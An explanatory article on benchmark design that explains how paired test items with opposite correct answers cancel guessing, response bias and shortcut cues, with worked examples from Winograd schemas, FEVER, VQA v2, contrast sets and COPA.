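# Paired test items with opposite correct answers: controlling for guessing and fixed response patterns in benchmarks

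## Why a benchmark score can exceed chance without the ability being tested

A benchmark can use paired test items with opposite correct answers so that a fixed habit of answering scores no better than chance. Here, a benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure an ability of an AI system, such as reading a chest X-ray or following events in a video. The result is usually the share of questions the system got right, and readers take a high score as evidence that the system has the ability. That inference holds only if there is no easier way to get the questions right. Often there is, and people who test animals, students and patients faced the same problem long before anyone tested a language model.

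### Items, guessers and baselines

An *item* is one question put to the system on its own, with one correct answer. For example, a photograph of a street with the question "Is the traffic light red?" is one item. *Item accuracy* is the share of items the system answers correctly. It means little unless we know what a system without the ability being tested would score.

The *chance level* is the expected score of a specified kind of guesser under a specified scoring rule. A guesser who picks at random among k options has a 1/k probability of being right on each item, so the chance level is 50% on yes-no items and 25% on items with four options. When a test mixes formats, the chance level is the average of 1/k over all items. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) give a chance level of 37.3% for QBench-Video, a video benchmark whose questions have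 two to four options.

A guesser can score above chance by favouring the more common answer. If 70 of 100 yes-no items have the answer "yes", someone who tosses a coin can expect to get 50 right, while someone who always says "yes" gets 70. A tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the item is called a *response bias*, and people have it too. In *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions*, 197 Dutch psychology students filled in a questionnaire that offered answers but contained no questions, and they still leaned towards "yes", "true" and "satisfied". The extreme case is a *constant answerer*, a system that gives the same answer to two items it ought to tell apart or, in the simplest form, to every item.

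For any benchmark, it is worth calculating the score a system would get by always giving the same answer to each type of question. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) did this for a set of computer-generated scenes with five graded questions each. It used the constant-answer score as a baseline b and rescaled raw accuracy a to (a − b)/(1 − b), so that constant answering scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. Raw accuracy rose for all sixteen models between the fourth question and the fifth, which asks what would follow from a change to the scene. But for the ten models accessed through a hosted service, the baseline also rose, from 27.5% to 41.4%, and only three of the ten improved after correction. Over all five questions, the weakest of these ten had a raw accuracy of 41.3% but a corrected score of 4.8%.

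A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a system predict the correct answer to a test item without the ability being tested. If correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, option length is a shortcut. Researchers usually look for shortcuts with a *partial-input baseline*, in which they give a system only part of each item, such as the question without the image, and measure its score. A score well above chance shows that the system can answer some items without the missing part, but not how it does so. The wording may contain a cue, general knowledge may be enough (most bananas in photographs are yellow), or the test may have been in the system's training data.

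### What a balanced answer key leaves in

One remedy for response bias is to balance the answer key, so that half the items have the answer "yes" and half "no". Here is an invented test with a balanced key and ten items, each about a different photograph. The last column shows the answers of a program that never opens the photographs and answers "yes" if the question has more than five words.

| Item | Question | Correct answer | Words | Program's answer |
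|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the kettle on the left burner red? | yes | 8 | yes |
| 2 | Is a cyclist waiting behind the parked van? | yes | 8 | yes |
| 3 | Is the smaller child holding a paper cup? | yes | 8 | yes |
| 4 | Is there a ladder against the garden wall? | yes | 8 | yes |
| 5 | Is it raining? | yes | 3 | no |
| 6 | Is there a dog? | no | 4 | no |
| 7 | Is there a boat? | no | 4 | no |
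| 8 | Is anyone smiling? | no | 3 | no |
| 9 | Is there a clock? | no | 4 | no |
| 10 | Is the door open? | no | 4 | no |

A system that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", gets five right. The word counter gets nine. Random guessing would get nine or more about once in 93 attempts, so a reader who knew only the score would reasonably conclude that the program can see.

Even careful writers can produce a test in which the wording of a question hints at its answer. When writing a question about a photograph, they can describe the colour and position of an object in it if the answer is "yes", but they have less to describe if the answer is "no" because the object is absent. The "yes" questions may therefore be more detailed.

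A little algebra shows what balancing does. Let p be the share of the "yes" items on which a system answers "yes", and q the share of the "no" items on which it also answers "yes". With a balanced key its item accuracy is

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2.

Let p be the proportion of "yes" items that a program answers "yes", and q the proportion of "no" items that it answers "yes". With equal numbers of each, any habit that ignores the item makes p equal q and gives a score of 50%. Balancing the key therefore controls for every pure response bias, however strong. It doesn't control for features that differ, even slightly, between the "yes" items and the "no" items, because a program that responds to them can have a higher p than q. For example, a program that counts words and answers "yes" only to long questions scores 90% if p = 0.8 and q = 0. Shortening the long questions would bring this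 program back to 50%, but it would remove only that one cue.

### Shortcuts in current benchmarks

TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether language models tell the truth, originally had four options per item, and picking the "odd one out" got a good share of the items right without the question. A second version has only one wrong option beside the right one. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out items. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the flawed commonsense test HellaSwag, has a similar problem. Models given only the options, without training on them, do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After training, Qwen3-4B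 scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Exam-style tests were less vulnerable to the same procedure, but the trained model still scored above chance. It reached 39% on MMLU, which takes its questions from human examinations and has a chance level of 25%. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU to ten options with extra wrong answers written by a language model, lowering chance to 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten-option questions about images, it reached 51% without the image or the question.

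These figures measure how much information the options carry, not how much of it a given system uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model which sees the whole item may not use the cue at all. Success from the options alone also doesn't always come from a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink on the list, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which is close to what the item's author wanted. The paper's tool therefore flags an item only if models solve it from the options and then fail to reconstruct the question.

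Some questions in video benchmarks can be answered without the earlier footage. OVO-Bench and StreamingBench both test whether streaming video systems, which take in footage as it arrives, can answer questions about events no longer on screen. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the two in *TwinPast* before building a paired benchmark of their own. Reviewers looked at 1,200 questions, each with its answer options and the three or four most recent frames, and judged whether those frames alone settled the answer. In a sample across all task types, they did for 54.75% of the OVO-Bench questions and 61% of the StreamingBench ones. This is not very surprising, since many of these questions are about the present. But the recent frames were also enough for 32% of 400 questions from tasks specifically about the past (25% in OVO-Bench and 39% in StreamingBench).

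Given the question and options but no video, the models Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek-Flash also answered 40.83% and 49.60% of 4,276 questions correctly. They still got about 45% right from the text among the historical questions for which the reviewers found no sufficient evidence in the recent frames, so their correct answers were not limited to questions that could be answered from those frames.

The clearest case in the audit is Hallucination Detection, a subset of OVO-Bench. All 186 questions the audit covered in this subset have the same correct answer, "Unable to answer", so a model that always gives that answer scores 100%. DeepSeek-Flash scored 88.71% on the subset without any video and 52.69% with 64 frames. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.89% and 37.63% under the same conditions. Because both models did better without the video, the subset can hardly show whether they distinguish questions the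 video answers from questions it does not.

Historical evidence can still help on these benchmarks. Yang and colleagues located the relevant frames by hand for 208 questions, and with those frames the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 77.88% to 87.02%. But ordinary accuracy counts correct answers the same way whether they come from the past, the last few seconds or the text, so it doesn't show which source the model used.

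Many other benchmarks have the same problem. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks with a series of attackers, programs that try to score without the ability being tested. At the lowest level, one attacker always picked the most frequent answer position, and another, the language model Claude Opus 5, saw only the options. On 78 of the 115 benchmarks, the options lifted accuracy significantly above chance. A benchmark counted as broken when an attacker came within five percentage points of a strong model that had the video, and 35 broke before any attacker had seen a frame. The share was 19% among benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that language models, which now help to write many of the questions and answers, leave patterns behind. However, a benchmark can also break because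 it is very hard, since a guesser will score close to a strong model that is itself near chance. This accounts for a good part of the breaks from options alone.

Piercy and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without the video. Without it, the model kept 51% of its full accuracy on average, but guessing alone would achieve much of that. Counting only the points above chance, the model kept 29%, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. The researchers also tried five simple rules that use no model, including "choose the longest option" and "choose the option least like the others". The best rule for each benchmark beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. Since they picked the best rule after seeing the results, a real guesser would do somewhat worse.

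### Older remedies, from animals and questionnaires

In experiments that train animals, the order of the trials can let an animal score above chance without learning the task. Typically, the animal chooses between left and right, and food lies behind one of them. Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, drew up five criteria for the order of the correct sides. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, restate them for a series of any length n, with A and B standing for the two sides: equal numbers of A and B; no more than three of the same in a row; at least n/5 of each in either half; at most n/2 changes from one side to the other; and a score near 50% for an animal that simply alternates, singly (ABAB) or in twos (AABB). The last criterion is needed because equal numbers of A and B don't prevent a fixed pattern of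 choices from scoring well. The order ABBBABAAAB has five of each, yet an animal that goes left, right, left, right gets eight of its ten trials correct, and experimenters often take 70% as proof of learning. However, Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, found a drawback to Gellermann's limit of three in a row. They simulated a chooser that followed its recent rewards and could not see the stimuli, and orders that kept to this limit led it into more one-sided runs of choices than fully random orders did.

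Questionnaire designers worded some items in reverse to counter yes-saying, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The Multidimensional Fatigue Inventory has ten statements such as "I feel tired" and ten such as "I feel fit", with answers on a five-point scale. A respondent who fully agrees with all twenty gets 5 points for fatigue on each of the first ten and 1 on each of the others. The total is 60, the middle of the range from 20 to 100, so agreeing with everything no longer produces a high fatigue score. It is doubtful that reversal does more than that. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, examined the answers of 700 patients and found no evidence that it had prevented response bias. They point out that a yes-sayer will agree to being both tired and fit, but so will somebody who misread one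 of the statements. In their data, the reversed items seemed mainly to add inattention and confusion.

Flipped pairs apply this balancing to individual items rather than to the test as a whole. Each item gets a partner that differs from it in one small respect and has the opposite correct answer. The features the two items share therefore can't indicate which answer is right, and a system that relies only on those features will give both items the same answer and get exactly one right.

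## How two items with opposite answers cancel a fixed pattern

The question "Is a cyclist waiting behind the parked van?" could be asked about two photographs that are identical except that the cyclist waits behind the van in the first and in front of it in the second, so the correct answers are "yes" and "no". A program that counts words and answers "yes" to long questions counts eight words both times, so it answers "yes" twice and gets one item right. Any other program that doesn't use the photographs does equally well.

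### The argument

Each item has a *shared part* s, which is identical in both items of a pair, and a *varied part* v, the small element that differs and decides the answer. In the example, v is the position of the cyclist and s is everything else, including the question. A flipped pair consists of the items (s, v₀) and (s, v₁), which have different correct answers, y₀ and y₁.

A deterministic rule that uses only the shared part s is a function f(s), so it gives the same answer to both items. If only two answers are possible, f(s) equals exactly one of y₀ and y₁, and the rule gets exactly one item right. With more than two possible answers, f(s) may equal neither, so the rule gets at most one right. A random rule that answers "yes" with probability r given s is right with probability r on the "yes" item and 1 − r on the "no" item, so it gets one right on average.

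This holds for any f, whether it is a word counter or a neural network with a trillion parameters, and the test's author doesn't need to know which cue f uses.

With a balanced answer key, only rules that ignore the item are limited to 50% accuracy. Flipped pairs extend this limit to every rule that uses only the shared parts of the items, however complex, because each "yes" item has a "no" partner with the same shared part.

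The guarantee also holds for any selection of whole pairs. In a test whose key is balanced only overall, most of the colour questions might have the answer "yes", and a system that always says "yes" would seem to be good at colour. In a test made of flipped pairs, that system scores exactly 50% on the colour questions.

This works only if the system answers each item without seeing its partner. A system that sees both and knows that their answers are opposite can guess one and give the opposite answer to the other, getting both right half the time.

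### The Winograd schema

The best-known early use of this design in AI is the Winograd schema. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They objected that the test rewards deception and evasive talk. They wanted short questions that any adult English speaker would find easy and a non-expert could grade.

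"The Winograd Schema Challenge" gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". The system has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. If "small" replaces "big", the sentence still makes sense but the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The two words need not be opposites. If Paul phones George but "he" wasn't successful, "he" means Paul, but changing "successful" to "available" makes the answer George. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 example described town councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

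Levesque and his co-authors worried that a programmer might find some trick based on word order, vocabulary or an unintended bias in how people phrase the questions. In ordinary text, for example, an ambiguous pronoun refers more often to the subject of the preceding sentence than to its object, which suggests a rule such as "choose the party mentioned first". This rule gives the right answer when the trophy is too big and the wrong answer when the suitcase is too small. Any other rule that ignores the switched word also gets one of the two questions right and the other wrong.

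The test was also meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that statistics from a large collection of text should not reveal the answer. Pairing alone can't ensure this, because a program could look up the switched word. The two switched words must also occur in similar contexts, as "given" and "received" do.

The test they proposed shows only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the switched word therefore has a 50% chance of being right on each question, and its right and wrong answers cancel only on average. On a test of 50 questions, the length they suggest, such a rule would get 33 or more right about once in 60 attempts. If the test instead used both sentences from 25 schemas, the rule would get exactly 25 right every time.

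The challenge itself is now history. Language models passed 90% on the original collection in 2019, and researchers later found weaknesses in the schemas.

### When the varied part gives the answer away

The cancellation argument applies only to rules that ignore the part of the item that changes within a pair. Suppose a test asks whether statements agree with a visitor guide, which lists a museum as open on Sundays. The true item is "The museum is open on Sundays", and its false partner is "The museum is not open on Sundays". If every pair is written like this, "not" always goes with "false", and a program can get both items of every pair right by checking for "not" and ignoring the guide.

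The author could change the guide in half of the pairs so that the museum closes on Sundays and the statement with "not" is true. That would stop "not" from giving away the answer, but it's the same remedy as balancing the answer key and works only for cues the author has thought of.

Levesque and colleagues warned about pairs that a program can answer without reading the whole sentence. In one pair, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other. Only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic. In a milder case, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast in one version and so slow in the other. Both vehicles can go fast, but people associate speed with racecars. Levesque and colleagues recommend replacing the racecar with a delivery truck, or using people's names chosen at random.

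### Two-by-two groups

A more general remedy is to vary both parts. A *two-by-two group* consists of four items, made by crossing two versions of one part with two versions of another, so that neither part alone predicts the answer. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, built such groups for fact-checking, where a system has to say whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. One of their groups is about the actor Tim Roth:

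| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supports | refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refutes | supports |

A rule that uses only the claim gives the same answer to both items in a row. Each row contains one "supports" and one "refutes", so the rule gets exactly one item right per row, or two of the four in the group. A rule that uses only the evidence gets exactly one right per column, which is also two of four. Knowing only the claim or only the evidence leaves the probability that "supports" is correct at one half.

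If we label the two versions of the claim 0 and 1, and do the same for the evidence, the answer is "refutes" when exactly one of an item's two labels is 1, and "supports" otherwise. Logicians call this relation *exclusive-or*. The group contains four flipped pairs, because the two items in each row share a claim and the two in each column share their evidence. Each claim and each piece of evidence therefore occurs once with each answer, so neither predicts the answer alone, whereas in a single pair the part that differs can. For example, a claim that contains "not" is supported in one item and refuted in the other.

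A system could also score the claim and the evidence text separately, add the two scores, and answer "supports" if the sum is above zero. Such a system can get at most three of the four items right. To get all four, it would need sums above zero for both "supports" items and sums of zero or less for both "refutes" items. This is impossible because each pair of items contains both claims and both texts once, so the two pairs have the same total score.

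Crude cues in the combination of claim and evidence still work. A program that checks whether the same nationality appears in both gets all four Tim Roth items right without understanding either text. Another of the paper's groups is harder to solve by matching words, because it starts with the claim that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life and evidence that he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles. Winoground and NaturalBench use the two-by-two layout with images, and TimeBlind uses it with videos.

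### Two experiments from 2019

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two unstated assumptions, called warrants. The system must choose the warrant that links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 77% in its best run after training on 1,210 such arguments. People without training on the task scored 80%.

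This seemed too good to Niven and Kao, so they looked for cues in the warrants. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time. On the test set it was right only 52% of the time, so this word can't explain much of BERT's score. But with only the warrants as input, BERT still reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised its best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's 77%. That sum is rather loose, since it combines the best of many runs, and gains from different inputs needn't add up.

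In their next, more convincing experiment, Niven and Kao gave every item a partner with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so a rule that uses only the warrants gets half the items right. The claim alone doesn't help either, because the two warrants come in random order. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original arguments and tested it on the mirrored set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

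However, BERT beat chance when they trained it on mirrored items too. They attribute this to regularities in how claims and warrants go together, which mirroring does not remove.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had already used mirrored items, but only in the training data. Models trained on them did no better than guessing, and the paper presented this as a sign that the task could not be solved from words and phrases alone. Niven and Kao's 71% from warrants alone shows that a good part of the original version could be.

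Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, later tested nine models on both versions without training them on the task. They inserted each warrant into the argument and counted the more probable text as the model's choice. The larger version of BERT scored 48% on the original items and 52% on the mirrored ones. The larger version of RoBERTa, a similar model trained on far more text, scored 54% and 60%. People scored 91%. None of the nine models did worse on the mirrored items, which fits the idea that BERT had learned its cues from the training arguments.

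Schuster and colleagues found a similar weakness in FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. BERT classified 61.7% of the claims correctly without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same one of the three labels. One reason was that annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in claims labeled "refutes".

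To remove such cues, the researchers took 239 claims with their evidence and wrote a new claim and a new piece of evidence for each, stating a contrary fact. Crossing old and new gave 956 items in two-by-two groups. They then tested three systems trained on FEVER:

| System | Ordinary FEVER items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

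The right baseline for the last column may be 33% rather than a chance level of 50%. The column covers generated items, which seems to mean the three new items in each group without the original. If a rule that uses only the claim gets the original right, it must get the item with the same claim and new evidence wrong. It gets one of the two items with the new claim right, so it scores one of three. The researchers had selected only originals that NSMN got right. If this reading is correct, NSMN did much better than a system that ignores the evidence, and its accuracy over complete groups would be about 69%.

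A result in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) supports the same conclusion. The paper's weak learner, a small model, scored 69% on ordinary FEVER and 43% on the symmetric set. A rule that uses only the claim would score exactly 50% on complete groups, but this is guaranteed only if every item in each group is scored.

Later work reported higher scores. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, applied the same crossing to edits of Wikipedia articles, where an old sentence supports one claim and its revision supports another. Together with edits written by annotators, this gave more than 400,000 items, enough to train on. When the evidence switched between supporting and refuting a claim, a model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases, rising to 86% after training on both FEVER and the new data. A larger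 model, ALBERT-xlarge, scored 87.1% on symmetric FEVER after ordinary FEVER training and 94.8% after training on the new data.

The annotators also had instructions to avoid copying phrases and numbers from the evidence into the claims, because supported claims would otherwise share more words with the evidence than refuted ones. This reduces the word-matching cue that remains in the Tim Roth group.

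*Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (2024) reused the symmetric design with less manual work by having GPT-4 write 250 new claims with evidence. Crossing the claims and evidence gave 1,000 Chinese items. Native speakers agreed with the labels in 89% of a sample, compared with 94% for the hand-written English set.

### Designs that look similar

Several other designs present the same material in more than one version, but they control for different things. The table shows how a constant answerer scores on each.

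| Design | What differs between versions | Correct answer | Result for a constant answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pair | the element that decides the answer | opposite | one of two right |
| K options in each rotated order | the letter in front of each option | same option, new letter | one of K right |
| Rewording | the phrasing | the same | both right or both wrong |
| Grammatical minimal pair | usually one word | the acceptable sentence | not applicable, as there is one comparison per pair |

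Changing the order of options cancels a preference for a position but not a preference for certain content. Suppose a system answers a four-option question four times, with the options rotated so that each occupies every position once. If it always chooses A, it is right exactly once. If it always chooses the longest option, it gives the same answer every time, so it is right either all four times or never.

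*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of language models on 12 benchmarks in this way. Its "flip rate" is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. A high flip rate is a bad sign, whereas in a flipped pair the answer ought to change. The paper measures bias by how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters A, B, C and so on, and proves that this unevenness equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the questions that flip. A question on which the model sticks to one option contributes one answer to every letter, so it adds no unevenness. A model that always chose the longest option would therefore have a bias score of zero.

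Position preference now seems to be a minor problem for strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When the answer options were shuffled, frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, which suggests random variation.

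Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, went beyond reordering by replacing wrong options with "none of the above" and cutting questions down to two options. They counted a question as correct only if the model got every version right, which lowered GPT-4o's score by at least ten percentage points. This rule is good at exposing lucky guesses, but a model can still pass by choosing the longest option, because if the correct option is the longest of five, it is also the longest in any pair that includes it.

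Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described the order of people in a line and asked, for example, whether Amy is in front of Dan. Each problem had a second version that reworded some of the statements, such as "Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob", and shuffled them without changing the correct answer. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort averaged over 99% on both versions for lines of up to that length.

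Rewording a problem reveals answers that depend on the phrasing, but it doesn't penalise a system that always answers "yes". Such a system gives matching answers to every reworded pair, and if "yes" is correct for half of the problems, it gets both versions right in half of the pairs. If the two items had opposite answers, it would never get both right. Jiang and Zhai balanced their answers and corrected the agreement rate for a general preference for "yes" or "no". The correction made a large difference for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs with eight people in the line but had a corrected agreement that averaged zero over all line lengths. When the problems used "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original versions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

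**Grammatical minimal pairs.** *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The researchers compute the probability a model assigns to each sentence and count the pair as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher one, rather than having the model judge each sentence separately. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, got 81.5% of the pairs right, and individual people agreed with the labels on 88.6%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which ran many models on a common set of tests, also scored BLiMP by direct comparison.

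Each pair here involves a single choice, so random guessing gets 50% of pairs right on average. The varied word can still give the answer away. A simple model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2% overall and 79.5% on irregular verb forms, where, for example, the bad sentence has "broken" in place of "broke".

Researchers compare sentences directly because a sentence's probability reflects more than its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues set out this argument formally in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026). GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Using 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, the researchers confirmed that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences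 are not compared in pairs. Critics of the method reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison differs from people in an important way.

Direct comparison also assumes that exactly one of the two sentences is acceptable, which a system answering a flipped pair has to determine itself. Suppose a model gives the good sentence a 90% chance of being grammatical and the bad one 70%. A direct comparison counts this as correct. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no" to each sentence separately, it says "yes" to both and gets the bad one wrong.

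## Building the pairs and checking them

Most tests made of flipped pairs start from an existing test or collection, which supplies one half of each pair. People can find or write the other half, and programs can search large collections for it.

### Partners that people find or write

VQA, published in 2015, is a large set of questions about photographs. The question writers could see each photograph and mostly asked about things that were in it, so a program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions without looking at any picture.

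For *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Goyal, Khot and colleagues looked for a second photograph for each question. A program picked the 24 photographs most similar to the original by comparing features computed by an image-recognition network. A worker then chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph also had to show a woman. Ten other workers answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

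The resulting benchmark, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million items, and nobody had to write a new question. But the method works only if one of the 24 photographs is suitable, and for 22% of the questions the workers found none. Some of these questions were about a small object that the similar photographs lacked, and others had an answer that hardly ever varies, such as the colour of bananas. In about 9% of the pairs, the ten workers gave the new photograph the same answer as the old one.

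By these figures, about a fifth of the items in VQA v2 have no partner with a different answer. This is probably one reason always answering "yes" scores 61% on the yes-no questions in the test set, rather than the 50% it would score if every item had such a partner. Another is that the official scoring gives credit for answers that only some of the ten workers gave.

Even so, the new photographs lowered the scores of models trained on the original VQA. A model given only the questions scored 48% on the original items and 41% on the balanced ones. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition and was also given the photographs, fell by about as much, from 60% to 54% overall and from 81% to 70% on yes-no questions. Training on a balanced set of the original size raised MCB's overall score on the balanced items to 56%, and training on the full balanced set, with twice as many items, raised it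 to 59%. Another model from the time got both items right in only 13.5% of pairs after training on the original data, and in 17.7% after training on the balanced data.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues edited items from ten existing language tests, in most cases changing the correct answer. In one film review, a director's efforts "add up to so very little". In the edited version they "come to fruition", and the correct label changes from negative to positive. An original item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The sets in this paper have between one and five edited versions on average, depending on the test.

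The editors were researchers who knew the tests well and had mostly created them. For most tests, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Sentence parsing took 15 minutes per edit because someone also had to mark up the grammar of the new sentence. One parsing pair is "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the first, "with" belongs to "talks", and in the second it belongs to "demanded". A parser that got 95.7% of grammatical links right on a standard test handled both sentences correctly in only 17.3% of such pairs. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser almost always chose an attachment based on the words before the prepositional phrase, regardless of what followed.

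For four of the tests, the researchers also measured their own accuracy, leaving out whoever had written the edits:

| Test | Model, original items | Model, edited items | Model, whole sets right | People, original items | People, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Perspectrum (for or against a claim) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
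| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| ROPES (applying a text to a new situation) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

On film reviews, the model lost almost ten points and people lost less than one, so the edited reviews were hardly more difficult in themselves. The result on Quoref is less clear, because people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1. A good part of the model's drop may come from edited items that are harder or more ambiguous.

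A contrast set doesn't always have balanced answers. In one example, the original statement about two photographs of dogs is true, and all four edited versions are false. A system that always answers "false" gets every edited item right and fails only on the original. The score therefore has to include the original, because accuracy on the edited items alone can't rule out a system that always gives the same answer.

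A third way to make a partner is to turn a wrong option into the right one. COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, asks a system to choose the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of a premise. The test was hard for a long time. According to *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), the best system had reached almost 85% when COPA became part of a larger set of benchmarks in 2019. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the options without the premise, and it chose correctly 59.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some ordinary words were clues to the answer. When "was" occurred in only one of the two options, for example, that option was correct 62% of the time.

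Five fluent English speakers then wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training items. In one item, the original premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the options are that the speaker bleached the shirt (correct) or patched it. The new premise is that the shirt no longer had a hole, which makes patching correct. Each option is now right once and wrong once, as in Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. Niven and Kao could get an opposite by negating a claim, but COPA premises have no ready-made opposites, so the writers had to invent them.

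Their instructions were to keep the new premise close to the old one in wording, length and style, and to avoid words from the options. If a model could recognise the new premises by their style, it could follow its usual shortcut on the original items and do the reverse on the new ones, getting both right wherever the shortcut works on the original.

Kavumba and colleagues used the new items only for training, and tested on COPA's original 500 test items. They called 190 of these "easy" because the model given no premise got them right in all three runs. BERT trained on the original items scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the other 310. After training on the balanced set, it scored 74.7% and 74.4%, and its overall accuracy fell by only two points. So BERT had used the cues but could do most of the task without them, whereas in Niven and Kao's experiment it dropped to chance. Kavumba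 and colleagues suggest that COPA is an easier task, and that BERT may have struggled with the negations in Niven and Kao's partner items.

### Partners that a program finds

Because writing good wrong options is hard even for experts, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, looked for pairs in existing tests. They started from 7,611 multiple-choice questions in six tests of commonsense and school science. Two questions can form a pair if each one's correct answer appears, in the same or nearly the same words, among the other's wrong options.

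Suppose "What fills a puddle?" has the correct answer "rain" and a wrong option "the sun", while "What dries wet laundry?" has the correct answer "the sun" and a wrong option "rainfall". The program drops all other options and offers "rain" and "the sun" for both questions, so the two items share the same options. Both options are usually plausible because each correct answer, or a close match, was already a wrong option for the other question. If the program paired questions at random, one option might be a number and the other an animal.

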